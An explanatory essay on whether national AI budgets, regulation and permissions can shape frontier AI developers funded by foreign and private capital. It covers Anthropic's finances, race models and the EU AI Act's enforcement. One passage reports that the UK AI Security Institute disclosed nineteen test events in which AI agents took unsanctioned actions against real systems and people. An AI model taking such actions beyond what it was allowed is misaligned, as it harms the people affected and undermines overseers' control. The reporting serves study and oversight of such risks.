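# Can national AI budgets and regulation shape frontier development against foreign capital flows?

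## What frontier developers need and what states can do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, tracks five of the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). All five belong to American companies, and most of their closest rivals are Chinese.

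Private and foreign investors provide frontier AI developers with far more money than most governments budget for AI. Whether national budgets and regulation can still influence how companies build these models, and how safe the models are, depends largely on what developers need from others. A state has influence where it can supply, refuse or attach conditions to something a developer cannot do without.

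### What a developer buys

A frontier developer's largest cost is compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had costs of US$9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, US$4.1 billion went on compute for research and training, US$2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests, and US$2.9 billion on everything else, including salaries. Epoch called these figures somewhat speculative because they rested on press reports.

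Anthropic's own accounts, published in October 2026 ahead of its stock-market listing, imply that compute made up roughly 58 percent of its costs in 2025, against 70 percent in Epoch's estimate. It spent US$7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of US$4.59 billion and an operating loss of US$8.06 billion, which implies operating costs of about US$12.65 billion. Compute still cost more than everything else combined, as it did for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. Anthropic's compute spending rose from US$433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly US$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

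Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. By Epoch AI's figures, a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about US$38 billion to build and equip and US$0.9 billion a year to operate. Developers struggle more to get a site with a large power connection and the permits to use it, and they can't create one quickly however much they spend.

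Frontier developers also need people. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. That is a small workforce for a company with US$35 billion of revenue over the preceding twelve months. It suggests that decisions about a few hundred visas could matter more than the size of the payroll implies.

### How the money arrives

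Revenue is the simplest source of funding. Anthropic took in US$16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from customers who pay based on usage. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Express.

Equity rounds, in which investors buy newly issued shares, came earlier and for years mattered more. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised US$141.1 billion since its founding and still held US$112.4 billion of cash. Some of its investors are also its suppliers. *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* (2026) records that Amazon had put in at least US$13 billion and agreed in April to invest up to US$20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spending more than US$100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

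Borrowing takes more arranging because lenders have little history by which to judge such a young company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed US$34.5 billion to a company set up only for this deal. That company buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems go into use, covers the shortfall on US$30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of US$29 billion. Lenders without that protection asked for 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion, partly because they are also repaid last.

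Other companies finance the buildings in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about US$15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Each will rent its building to Fluidstack, which supplies data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Anthropic will own neither the chips nor the buildings. A government that wanted to act on this equipment would have to deal with a landlord, several lenders and a power utility as well as the developer.

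Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its evidence comes from one unusually successful company, Anthropic. But Anthropic had less than US$9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the building programme in November 2025, and much of the debt was arranged before its sales took off, so lenders were not simply responding to its revenue. If the conclusion holds more widely, frontier developers can already get money elsewhere, and they may value a power connection from a government more than a grant.

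The most recent source of capital is the stock market. Anthropic raised US$81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, more than the US$75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Comparisons between figures of this size and a public budget need to distinguish outlays from commitments and announcements. An outlay is money spent in a given period. A commitment is a promise of money, often over many years, and an announcement may not even be a promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will spend up to US$120.5 billion by 2029 under its agreements with SpaceXAI, and thezvi puts its total compute commitments at roughly US$800 billion. Its outlay on compute in the third quarter of 2026 was just under US$10 billion. Both of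 the last two figures are correct, but the commitments are about eighty times the quarterly outlay, so the choice between them can greatly change how weak governments appear.

### Whose money is foreign

Foreign capital is equity, debt or infrastructure finance from outside a developer's home state, the country where it has its headquarters. For an American developer, this includes money from investors in the Gulf, Japan or Singapore.

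In Abu Dhabi or Brussels, by contrast, the foreign money is American, and it arrives when a US company builds a data centre or opens an office. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, includes a photograph of a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi in November 2025 for Stargate, an infrastructure initiative led by OpenAI. A finance minister who worries about foreign capital may therefore fear that foreign investors will gain influence over a domestic company, or that they will build in another country instead.

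Some foreign capital comes from other states. Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* reports that Anthropic's shareholders include two Singaporean state investors, GIC and Temasek, and the UAE-backed fund MGX, as well as Samsung Electronics, a private South Korean company. GIC, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), has invested more than US$4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* puts its stake at about 1 percent. In August 2026, GIC also joined Anthropic and the Australian firm Macquarie in a partnership to build data centres. A fund owned by Singapore's government is thus helping to pay for Anthropic training runs that the government does not regulate.

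### Spending, rules and permissions

State levers fall into three kinds.

Spending covers grants, purchases of shares, publicly owned compute and government contracts for AI services. India's IndiaAI Mission is a plain example. It is a commitment of 100 billion rupees, or about US$1.14 billion, which Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, describe as a mix of state-backed computing infrastructure and AI tools that private firms develop for Indian languages. (Anthropic spent about that much on compute in eleven days of the third quarter of 2026.)

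Rules are duties that a company must meet, enforced through audits and fines. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading case. It created a legal category for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Developers of models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties, including evaluating the model.

Permissions are approvals that a company needs before it can act: export licences, visas, building permits, grid connections, and clearance from investment screening, in which a government reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and the models went offline, according to The Executive Brief's *Commerce can shut Anthropic down*. The order needed almost no budget.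 Fortune (2026) reported the objection that such sudden orders discourage research, since OpenAI may now hesitate over its next release. It also reported the concern that foreign customers may gradually switch to models from their own countries.

A state's permission matters most at a chokepoint, which is a supply, service or legal approval that developers need and few states control. Advanced chips are the usual example, because American firms design most of them and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

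### Home states, host countries and middle powers

The same policy tool can do more for some states than for others. A developer's home state can act on the company directly. It can tax the company, license it, inspect its offices or order it to stop serving a group of customers, as the Commerce Department did. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, and California has used this position too. Its Senate Bill 53 of 2025 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

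A host country is one where a foreign developer has data centres or offices. Its law covers what is physically there, so it can withhold a power connection, inspect a building or set conditions on the chips inside. It has no comparable authority over a model that the same company trains in another country.

A middle power has a sizeable market or industry but no frontier developer of its own. The EU, taken as a bloc, is one. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that each such state must govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax". France and Canada are harder to classify because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but outside estimates of their training compute place both companies below the frontier. A middle power does control market access, the legal permission to sell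 or offer a product in its territory, and the conduct of the businesses and public bodies that use AI at home.

In practice, these states have made little use of that control. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI provisions of twenty jurisdictions for duties to assess risks, evaluate models, respect prohibitions and report serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. The study is a working draft and its dataset is still changing. It also counts what governments have enacted, which is weak evidence of what they could enact.

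A state can have more than one kind of influence over frontier developers. The United Arab Emirates has no frontier developer of its own, but it hosts an American data-centre project and owns part of an American developer through MGX. It may therefore have influence as a host and shareholder, but not as a regulator.

### What counts as a safety outcome

A safety outcome is a change in how dangerous a model is, or in how people test, secure, release or withdraw it. Governments often claim success in AI policy on other grounds, two of which are easy to confuse with safety.

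One is a change in access, such as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which restricted access based on users' nationality. The order resembled a withdrawal because it temporarily took two models off the market, but a model that returns unaltered for a narrower group of customers is as capable of harm as it was before. Restricting access may still be sensible, for instance if the concern is a foreign intelligence service.

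The other is industrial strength. Many middle powers pursue sovereign AI, a policy of gaining national control over some part of AI, such as data centres, models or data. The Chatham House paper recommends four routes to it: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several of them. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

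S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

D stands for control over data, C for compute, M for models and N for the fit between AI systems and local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w represent a government's priorities. Control over data, for example, grows with spending x as 1 − e^(−ax), where a measures how well the country's institutions turn money into capacity, so each additional rupee or euro buys a little less than the one before. Control over models also gains from the product of D and C, so money for models achieves less where data or compute lags. The formula is a reasonable, if very stylised, guide to dividing a budget. But no term in the sum measures how dangerous a model is, so a country could raise its score on all four while its citizens keep using models with the same flaws.

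Testing is harder to classify. When a government starts to examine models before their release, it changes how they are tested, which is by definition a safety outcome. The value of that change depends on what happens after the tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. If a developer retrains a model or delays its release in response to such a finding, the state has influenced the model or its release as well as the testing. But almost all of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lack the power to act on their results.

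### Four views of the levers

Opinions differ on how much states can influence frontier development. Some hold that money, data centres and researchers move between countries too easily for national governments to keep much influence. Supporters of regulation answer that a developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules, wherever it trains its models. Advocates of public investment think states have the best chance if they pay for compute, hold shares or buy AI services in bulk, and attach safety conditions to the money. Others think budgets matter much less than control over chips and the models themselves, which a handful of states can exercise by granting or refusing permission.

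## The case that mobile capital leaves national governments little influence

A developer that dislikes a country's rule can move its headquarters, build its next data centre abroad or stop selling there, and its investors can put their money into a competitor. Sceptics of national AI policy argue that a government can therefore impose only what developers are willing to accept. They also doubt that a rule achieves much even when a developer accepts it, because a careful company may lose to a careless one.

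### How much a developer will accept

Economists use the term regulatory competition for the rivalry between governments that try to attract or keep mobile companies by offering lighter rules. Its basic logic fits in one line. A developer accepts a burden b at home only if

b ≤ (V − A) + M

The burden b is everything the home state's rules cost the developer, including staff, testing, lost sales and delay. V is the profit the developer expects at home before paying for those rules. A is the profit it expects in the most attractive other country after paying for the rules there. M is the cost of moving, including the months of work the developer would lose. All four cover the same period. The inequality comes from comparing V − b, which the developer keeps if it stays, with A − M, which it keeps if it leaves.

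In an invented example, a developer expects US$100 billion over five years at home and US$90 billion in the best alternative country, but moving would cost US$15 billion, which leaves US$75 billion abroad. The home state can therefore impose a burden of up to US$25 billion before the company does better by leaving. A rule that costs US$10 billion leaves the company with US$90 billion at home, so it stays, while a rule that costs US$30 billion leaves it with US$70 billion, so it moves. If a foreign government then offers tax cuts and contracts that raise the alternative to US$96 billion, and pays US$9 billion of the moving costs, the ceiling drops to US$10 billion even though the home state has changed nothing.

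The cost of moving protects a government only where the company has already built something. A planned data centre costs almost nothing to move, so the ceiling for new investment is closer to V − A, or US$10 billion in the first version of the example. Sceptics focus on capital because a foreign fund that prefers a site in Texas to one in France doesn't have to relocate anything.

The ceiling limits how much a rule can cost, which is different from how much safety it can provide. A duty to report serious incidents might cost a developer a few salaries. An order to hold back a finished model for three months could cost it far more than all its paperwork, so the sceptics' argument is strongest against rules that cause delays.

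### What ties a developer to its home state

Power and chips are the hardest inputs for governments to match. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (2026), by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined the idea of luring Anthropic to Europe after its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. It reported that the company had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service on a 2.2-gigawatt campus, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The chips are not identical, but at about seventeen to one, Europe's public capacity was clearly far smaller. Europe could not close the gap quickly. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build.

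American capital markets also discourage AI companies from leaving. Leicht expected that a move would wreck Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing, because the company would have to reassure investors again and sell its shares on a smaller exchange. Talent clusters also discourage a move, since employees who refuse to relocate can join a nearby rival. Customers give a government more influence only if the company must be in the country to serve them, as it might have to be for defence work. It can sell to most others from anywhere.

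A home government can also weaken its own influence over a developer by giving it less reason to stay. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Leicht lists what other democracies could offer to attract developers: long government contracts, quick permits for data centres and their power plants, lower corporate taxes, looser copyright and data rules, and investment from sovereign wealth and pension funds. He thinks such offers could draw a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business abroad, but not a whole company.

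An American developer that wanted to leave might be unable to. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how the US government could stop it. Without approval from Congress, the president can use export regulations to keep AI chips in the country and emergency economic powers to block the transfer of money, equipment and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A frontier developer would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. If it left its chips behind, it would still need new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, as well as a bank willing to risk its US business.

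Redwood concludes that developers will no longer be able to resist regulation by threatening to relocate, as they have before. In the inequality, M becomes so large that competition from abroad barely limits Washington. No frontier developer has tested this, and the argument depends on the government wanting to stop a departure, but the legal powers exist and a move of that size would be impossible to hide. These powers don't help California, because a company that moves to Texas exports nothing, and they don't stop a developer from building its next data centre abroad with Washington's approval.

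Middle powers are in a much weaker position. They have no frontier developer to keep, so developers decide only whether to sell there, and leaving might mean closing an office. The most a middle power can impose in costs is then roughly a developer's profit from that market. In January 2025 Leicht warned that compliance costs could make it unprofitable for developers to offer their full range of products in a middle power. He added that the EU's economy had long been large enough to make technology companies accept its rules, but that this influence had "lately started failing".

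How far developers can move is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies by country. The sceptics' argument that developers can simply move elsewhere is weak for the United States, which has the chips, the capital markets and the power to stop them leaving. It is much stronger for a small country that can offer them only customers.

### Why a rule on one developer may change little

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalized the argument about careless rivals in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 through the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

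Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability equal to its team's safety level s. The losing teams' safety levels have no effect because those teams never finish.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to end in disaster.

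Armstrong and his co-authors worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In each case below, s cannot exceed 1.

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e).
- If all capabilities are public, the winner chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

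With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the first formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and so a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous, while a larger μ makes it safer because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

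The same set-up can show what happens when a government regulates some of the teams. Suppose teams A, B and C have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and enmity is 1. A rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the teams it covers. The numbers are invented, and the results follow from the model, ignoring exact ties.

| Teams the rule covers | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
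|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0.1 | 90% |
| A | B | 0.1 | 90% |
| A and B | C | 0.3 | 70% |
| A, B and C | A | 0.6 | 40% |

A rule that binds only A does not make the AI that gets built any safer. It raises A's own safety level fivefold but cuts A's score to 0.4, so B takes the lead and builds the AI instead. B's lead over C is as narrow as A's lead over B had been, so B can take no more precaution than A could.

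Without team C, the same rule on A would reduce the chance of disaster from 90 to 60 percent. B would then have only the slowed-down A to beat, and could win with a safety level of 0.4. The pessimistic result thus depends on a third team close behind the first two, and people can observe how close real developers are. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the United States at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An American rule that delays the country's developers by six weeks would leave most of such a lead intact, while a one-year delay would not.

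The gap may also be growing. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) that companies just behind the leaders are falling further behind in capital and chips. If he is right, the US government has more room to regulate than the sceptics think. A US rule could also cover several leading developers at once, which is closer to the lower rows of the table than to a rule on A alone.

Some of the model's other assumptions are harder to defend for the present industry. It has a single finish line, whereas developers release competing AI models every few months, and one in third place can still do harm. It treats every precaution as lost speed, though some customers will pay for a safer product. In the model, the leader also uses its whole lead for safety whenever enmity is complete. A real company might use that lead to gain market share instead, in which case a rule could improve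 safety without the company losing first place.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Middle powers face both difficulties, since they cannot hold on to a frontier developer and their rules do not automatically reach its rivals. Leicht goes further and argues that they harm themselves by trying to regulate frontier development at all, an attempt he calls "always a long shot; today it's actively harmful". He makes this argument mainly in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), which he addressed to people who work on the most serious risks of AI.

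Leicht first argues that the EU's AI Act can affect how models are developed, despite the objection that it formally sets conditions only for entering a market. A developer that needs the EU market, and cannot afford to build a separate model for it, has to change how it develops the model it sells everywhere. He thinks the drafters intended this effect.

He then argues that the pressure fails once a requirement becomes a real burden. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is an effective way to apply the Act, but he expects developers facing such a burden to ask the US government for help and the EU to back down. He also doubts that the transparency Europe has gained goes far enough beyond California's Senate Bill 53 to justify the effort.

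Leicht thinks rules that apply abroad work best when few politicians are watching, because mid-level officials can then settle the details and companies can build their procedures around them before anyone objects. He regards the EU's data protection law as a success of this kind. AI, however, now has the attention of presidents, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming of such rules.

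He expects no more from international agreements. He sees no way that the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy, even if a majority at the United Nations signed an agreement. He says a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI honestly describes what real pressure would require, including a threat by middle powers to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Any country that joined such a plan would have a strong incentive to abandon the others, and he considers it impossible to win support for the plan.

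In Leicht's view, bargaining for global safety rules weakens a middle power's leverage and safety advocates' credibility. A middle power has few things that Washington or a developer wants, and if it trades them for safety rules that benefit the whole world, it cannot trade them for something its own citizens need. Safety advocates who ask for this seem indifferent to the national interest, so ministers stop listening to them on other subjects. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports.

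Leicht thinks citizens most need access to the best AI. His *Import Imperatives* (2026) describes three risks for a country that depends on foreign models: suppliers could raise prices, ration service when chips are short, or cut the country off. He wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers, and in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* he suggests offering sites, electricity, funding and political tolerance for data centres in return. He thinks safety work in these countries should then concentrate on defending against misuse and helping workers and institutions adapt. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, a White House adviser on AI, argue that middle powers can even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht has also estimated the cost of a joint model for allied democracies, which Tom Reed reports as about US$500 billion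 over four years, though the model would have no business case.

Much of this is a forecast. Leicht's claim that the EU would retreat from a damaging confrontation is plausible given the pressure he describes, but only an attempt to enforce a burdensome requirement can show whether he is right. Other middle powers offer little evidence because few have tried to enforce one. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea base legal duties on a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it. Most of the other jurisdictions they studied regulate how people use AI, which Schwab and colleagues describe as the shift Leicht recommends.

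That restraint did not protect access in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Japan, which Schwab and colleagues found had no binding provisions on general-purpose AI, lost access along with the EU. When the restrictions eased on 30 June, only approved US government bodies and participants in Anthropic's limited-access programme regained access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Fable 5 returned a day later with stronger safeguards. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* warns that such treatment pushes allies towards building their own AI. Leicht could answer that the episode shows that countries need agreements backed by data centres on their own soil. But it is still evidence against the idea that a country can secure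 reliable access by not regulating developers.

Declining leverage can also support the opposite policy. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that middle powers should press their demands now, because each year of waiting leaves them weaker against the United States. It says they should ask, among other things, to see the documents that specify how powerful AI systems in the US government should behave. Leicht agrees that these countries are losing influence, but favors using what remains to secure access rather than to shape how American AI behaves. Which use is better depends partly on whether a government can ask for both without losing either.

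In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht accepts that middle powers could still slow frontier development, either by withholding parts of the chip supply chain or by passing rules that reduce developers' foreign revenue and so discourage investment. He treats this as a danger, since only a desperate government would accept the damage to its own economy. If he is right, middle powers' remaining influence is better suited to slowing frontier AI than to making it safer.

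## The case that regulators can bind developers through market access

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a frontier developer must follow EU rules to sell to them legally. Supporters of regulation think this gives European officials influence over models that companies train in California. A developer that has to test a model more thoroughly for European customers may find it simplest to sell the same model everywhere, so the rule can affect what customers outside the EU receive even if no other government adopts it.

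Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 paper and set it out at length in a 2020 book, with examples such as the EU's rules on personal data and chemicals. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies her account to AI. It distinguishes a de facto effect, where companies follow EU rules in other countries though no law requires it, from a de jure effect, where other governments write similar rules.

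### When one market's rule applies everywhere

A company that faces a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. Siegmann and Anderljung draw these choices as a decision tree, which two inequalities can express. The company stays if

P ≥ K

and it sells one compliant version worldwide if

D ≥ G

P is the profit a company expects from the EU before compliance costs. K is the cost of complying there, including any sales the company loses because the product has become slower or less useful. D is the cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world. G is what the company gives up outside the EU if everyone gets the compliant version.

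In practice a company makes both decisions at once. Staying costs K plus the smaller of D and G, so it stays if P ≥ K + min(D, G). In the invented cases below, P is US$10 billion and K is US$2 billion.

| Cost of a separate version (D) | Cost of one global version (G) | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| US$3 billion | US$1 billion | Sell the compliant version everywhere |
| US$0.5 billion | US$1 billion | Sell two versions |
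| US$12 billion | US$9 billion | Leave the EU |

The last case is a problem for supporters of regulation. Companies apply a European rule worldwide because maintaining a separate version for Europe is expensive, but if applying the rule worldwide is also very expensive, they may prefer to leave the European market. The Brussels effect therefore works best for safety measures that are expensive to confine to one market and fairly cheap to apply everywhere.

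Siegmann and Anderljung name five factors that make a de facto effect more likely. The first is a large EU market, which raises P and, if it is large relative to the rest of the world, also makes one global version more attractive. The second is EU rules that are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would have no stricter standard to extend to other markets. The third is officials with the skill to write workable rules and the ability to punish companies that ignore them. The fourth is customers who tend to keep buying when a product becomes more expensive or less capable, which keeps K and G low. The fifth is a high cost of differentiation, which is D in the inequality. D is highest where compliance requires what they call early forking, where a company must change something fundamental at the start of development and then maintain two products in parallel.

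They expected a de facto effect for parts of the AI Act, particularly for high-risk products such as medical devices. They expected little effect from requiring labels on chatbots, because a developer can add a notice for European users without changing the rest of the product. But they analyzed the European Commission's draft of April 2021, which placed no specific duties on general-purpose models. They thought the Act could also have this effect on such models if compliance required fundamental changes to them.

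### What the AI Act asks of developers

The final Act regulates general-purpose models directly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the rules treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. The developer of such a model must document it, give information to regulators and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

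Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest this. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act exempts freely licensed open-source models from some documentation duties, but the think tank interface points out that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

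The duties apply to models released since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it writes a framework explaining how it will assess and manage these risks. The developer then evaluates each model before release, sends the AI Office a report on it, and reports incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

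According to Schwab and colleagues, the Code includes an obligation not to proceed that covers loss of control. This may be the most important duty in the regime, because it could stop a release rather than just require documentation. But none of the prohibitions in their study of twenty jurisdictions takes effect at a set capability threshold, so whether the duty applies depends largely on the developer's own judgement of the risk.

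Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The developer of the Grok models, which Soares lists as X and is now called SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code. Four of the five large American developers that Epoch AI tracks have therefore accepted the chapter that matters most for safety, at least on paper.

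Signing the Code is voluntary, and a recent amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone. Developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only an official EU technical standard would give them a formal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but it can use another method. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, thinks the AI Office expects companies that haven't signed to match all three chapters in some other way. If he is right, refusing to sign saves a developer little work.

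### What the Commission can do to a developer that refuses

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

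The maximum fine depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. For Anthropic, a fine based on 2025 revenue of US$4.59 billion could reach about US$138 million, roughly what the company spent on compute every thirty hours in the third quarter of 2026.

News reports often give a developer's run rate, which is revenue over a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a year. For a company growing this fast, the run rate can be far higher than turnover. Anthropic's run rate in November 2025 was below US$9 billion, and 3 percent of US$9 billion is US$270 million, nearly double the real maximum for that year. The maximum will rise sharply once it is based on the 2026 accounts. If 2026 turnover matches the US$35 billion that Anthropic took in over the twelve months to September, the maximum will be US$1.05 billion.

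Even so, a fine alone may cost a developer less than compliance. Suppose a duty costs US$50 million to meet, and a developer sees a one-in-ten chance that the Commission will impose the full US$138 million fine for ignoring it. The expected fine is only about US$14 million. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of losing a European business that earns US$2 billion in profit, the expected loss rises by US$200 million and compliance becomes the better choice. The power to close the market is therefore the stronger threat, provided developers believe the Commission would use it.

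In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened with earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. An order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### The first four months of enforcement

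The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.

In one set of questions, on safety and security, the Office asked how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor them after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part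 in informal talks with the Office.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For some AI systems, a developer can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives the Office a misleading answer. Mondaq, however, describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then evaluate the model.

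These are early steps in a slow procedure. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model, ordered it to change a model or restricted a model's sale under these rules. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The extra time helps officials build a case, but a fine imposed five years after a model's release does little to make that model safer.

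Staffing is another constraint. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The Office has hired outside help, including METR, which tests frontier models and supports the Office's work on assessing loss-of-control risk. It has also opened an anonymous channel for people who work with developers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on a developer's model and suspect that it breaks the rules. Such reports could matter more than the unit's size, since employees know about problems that an outside evaluator might never find.

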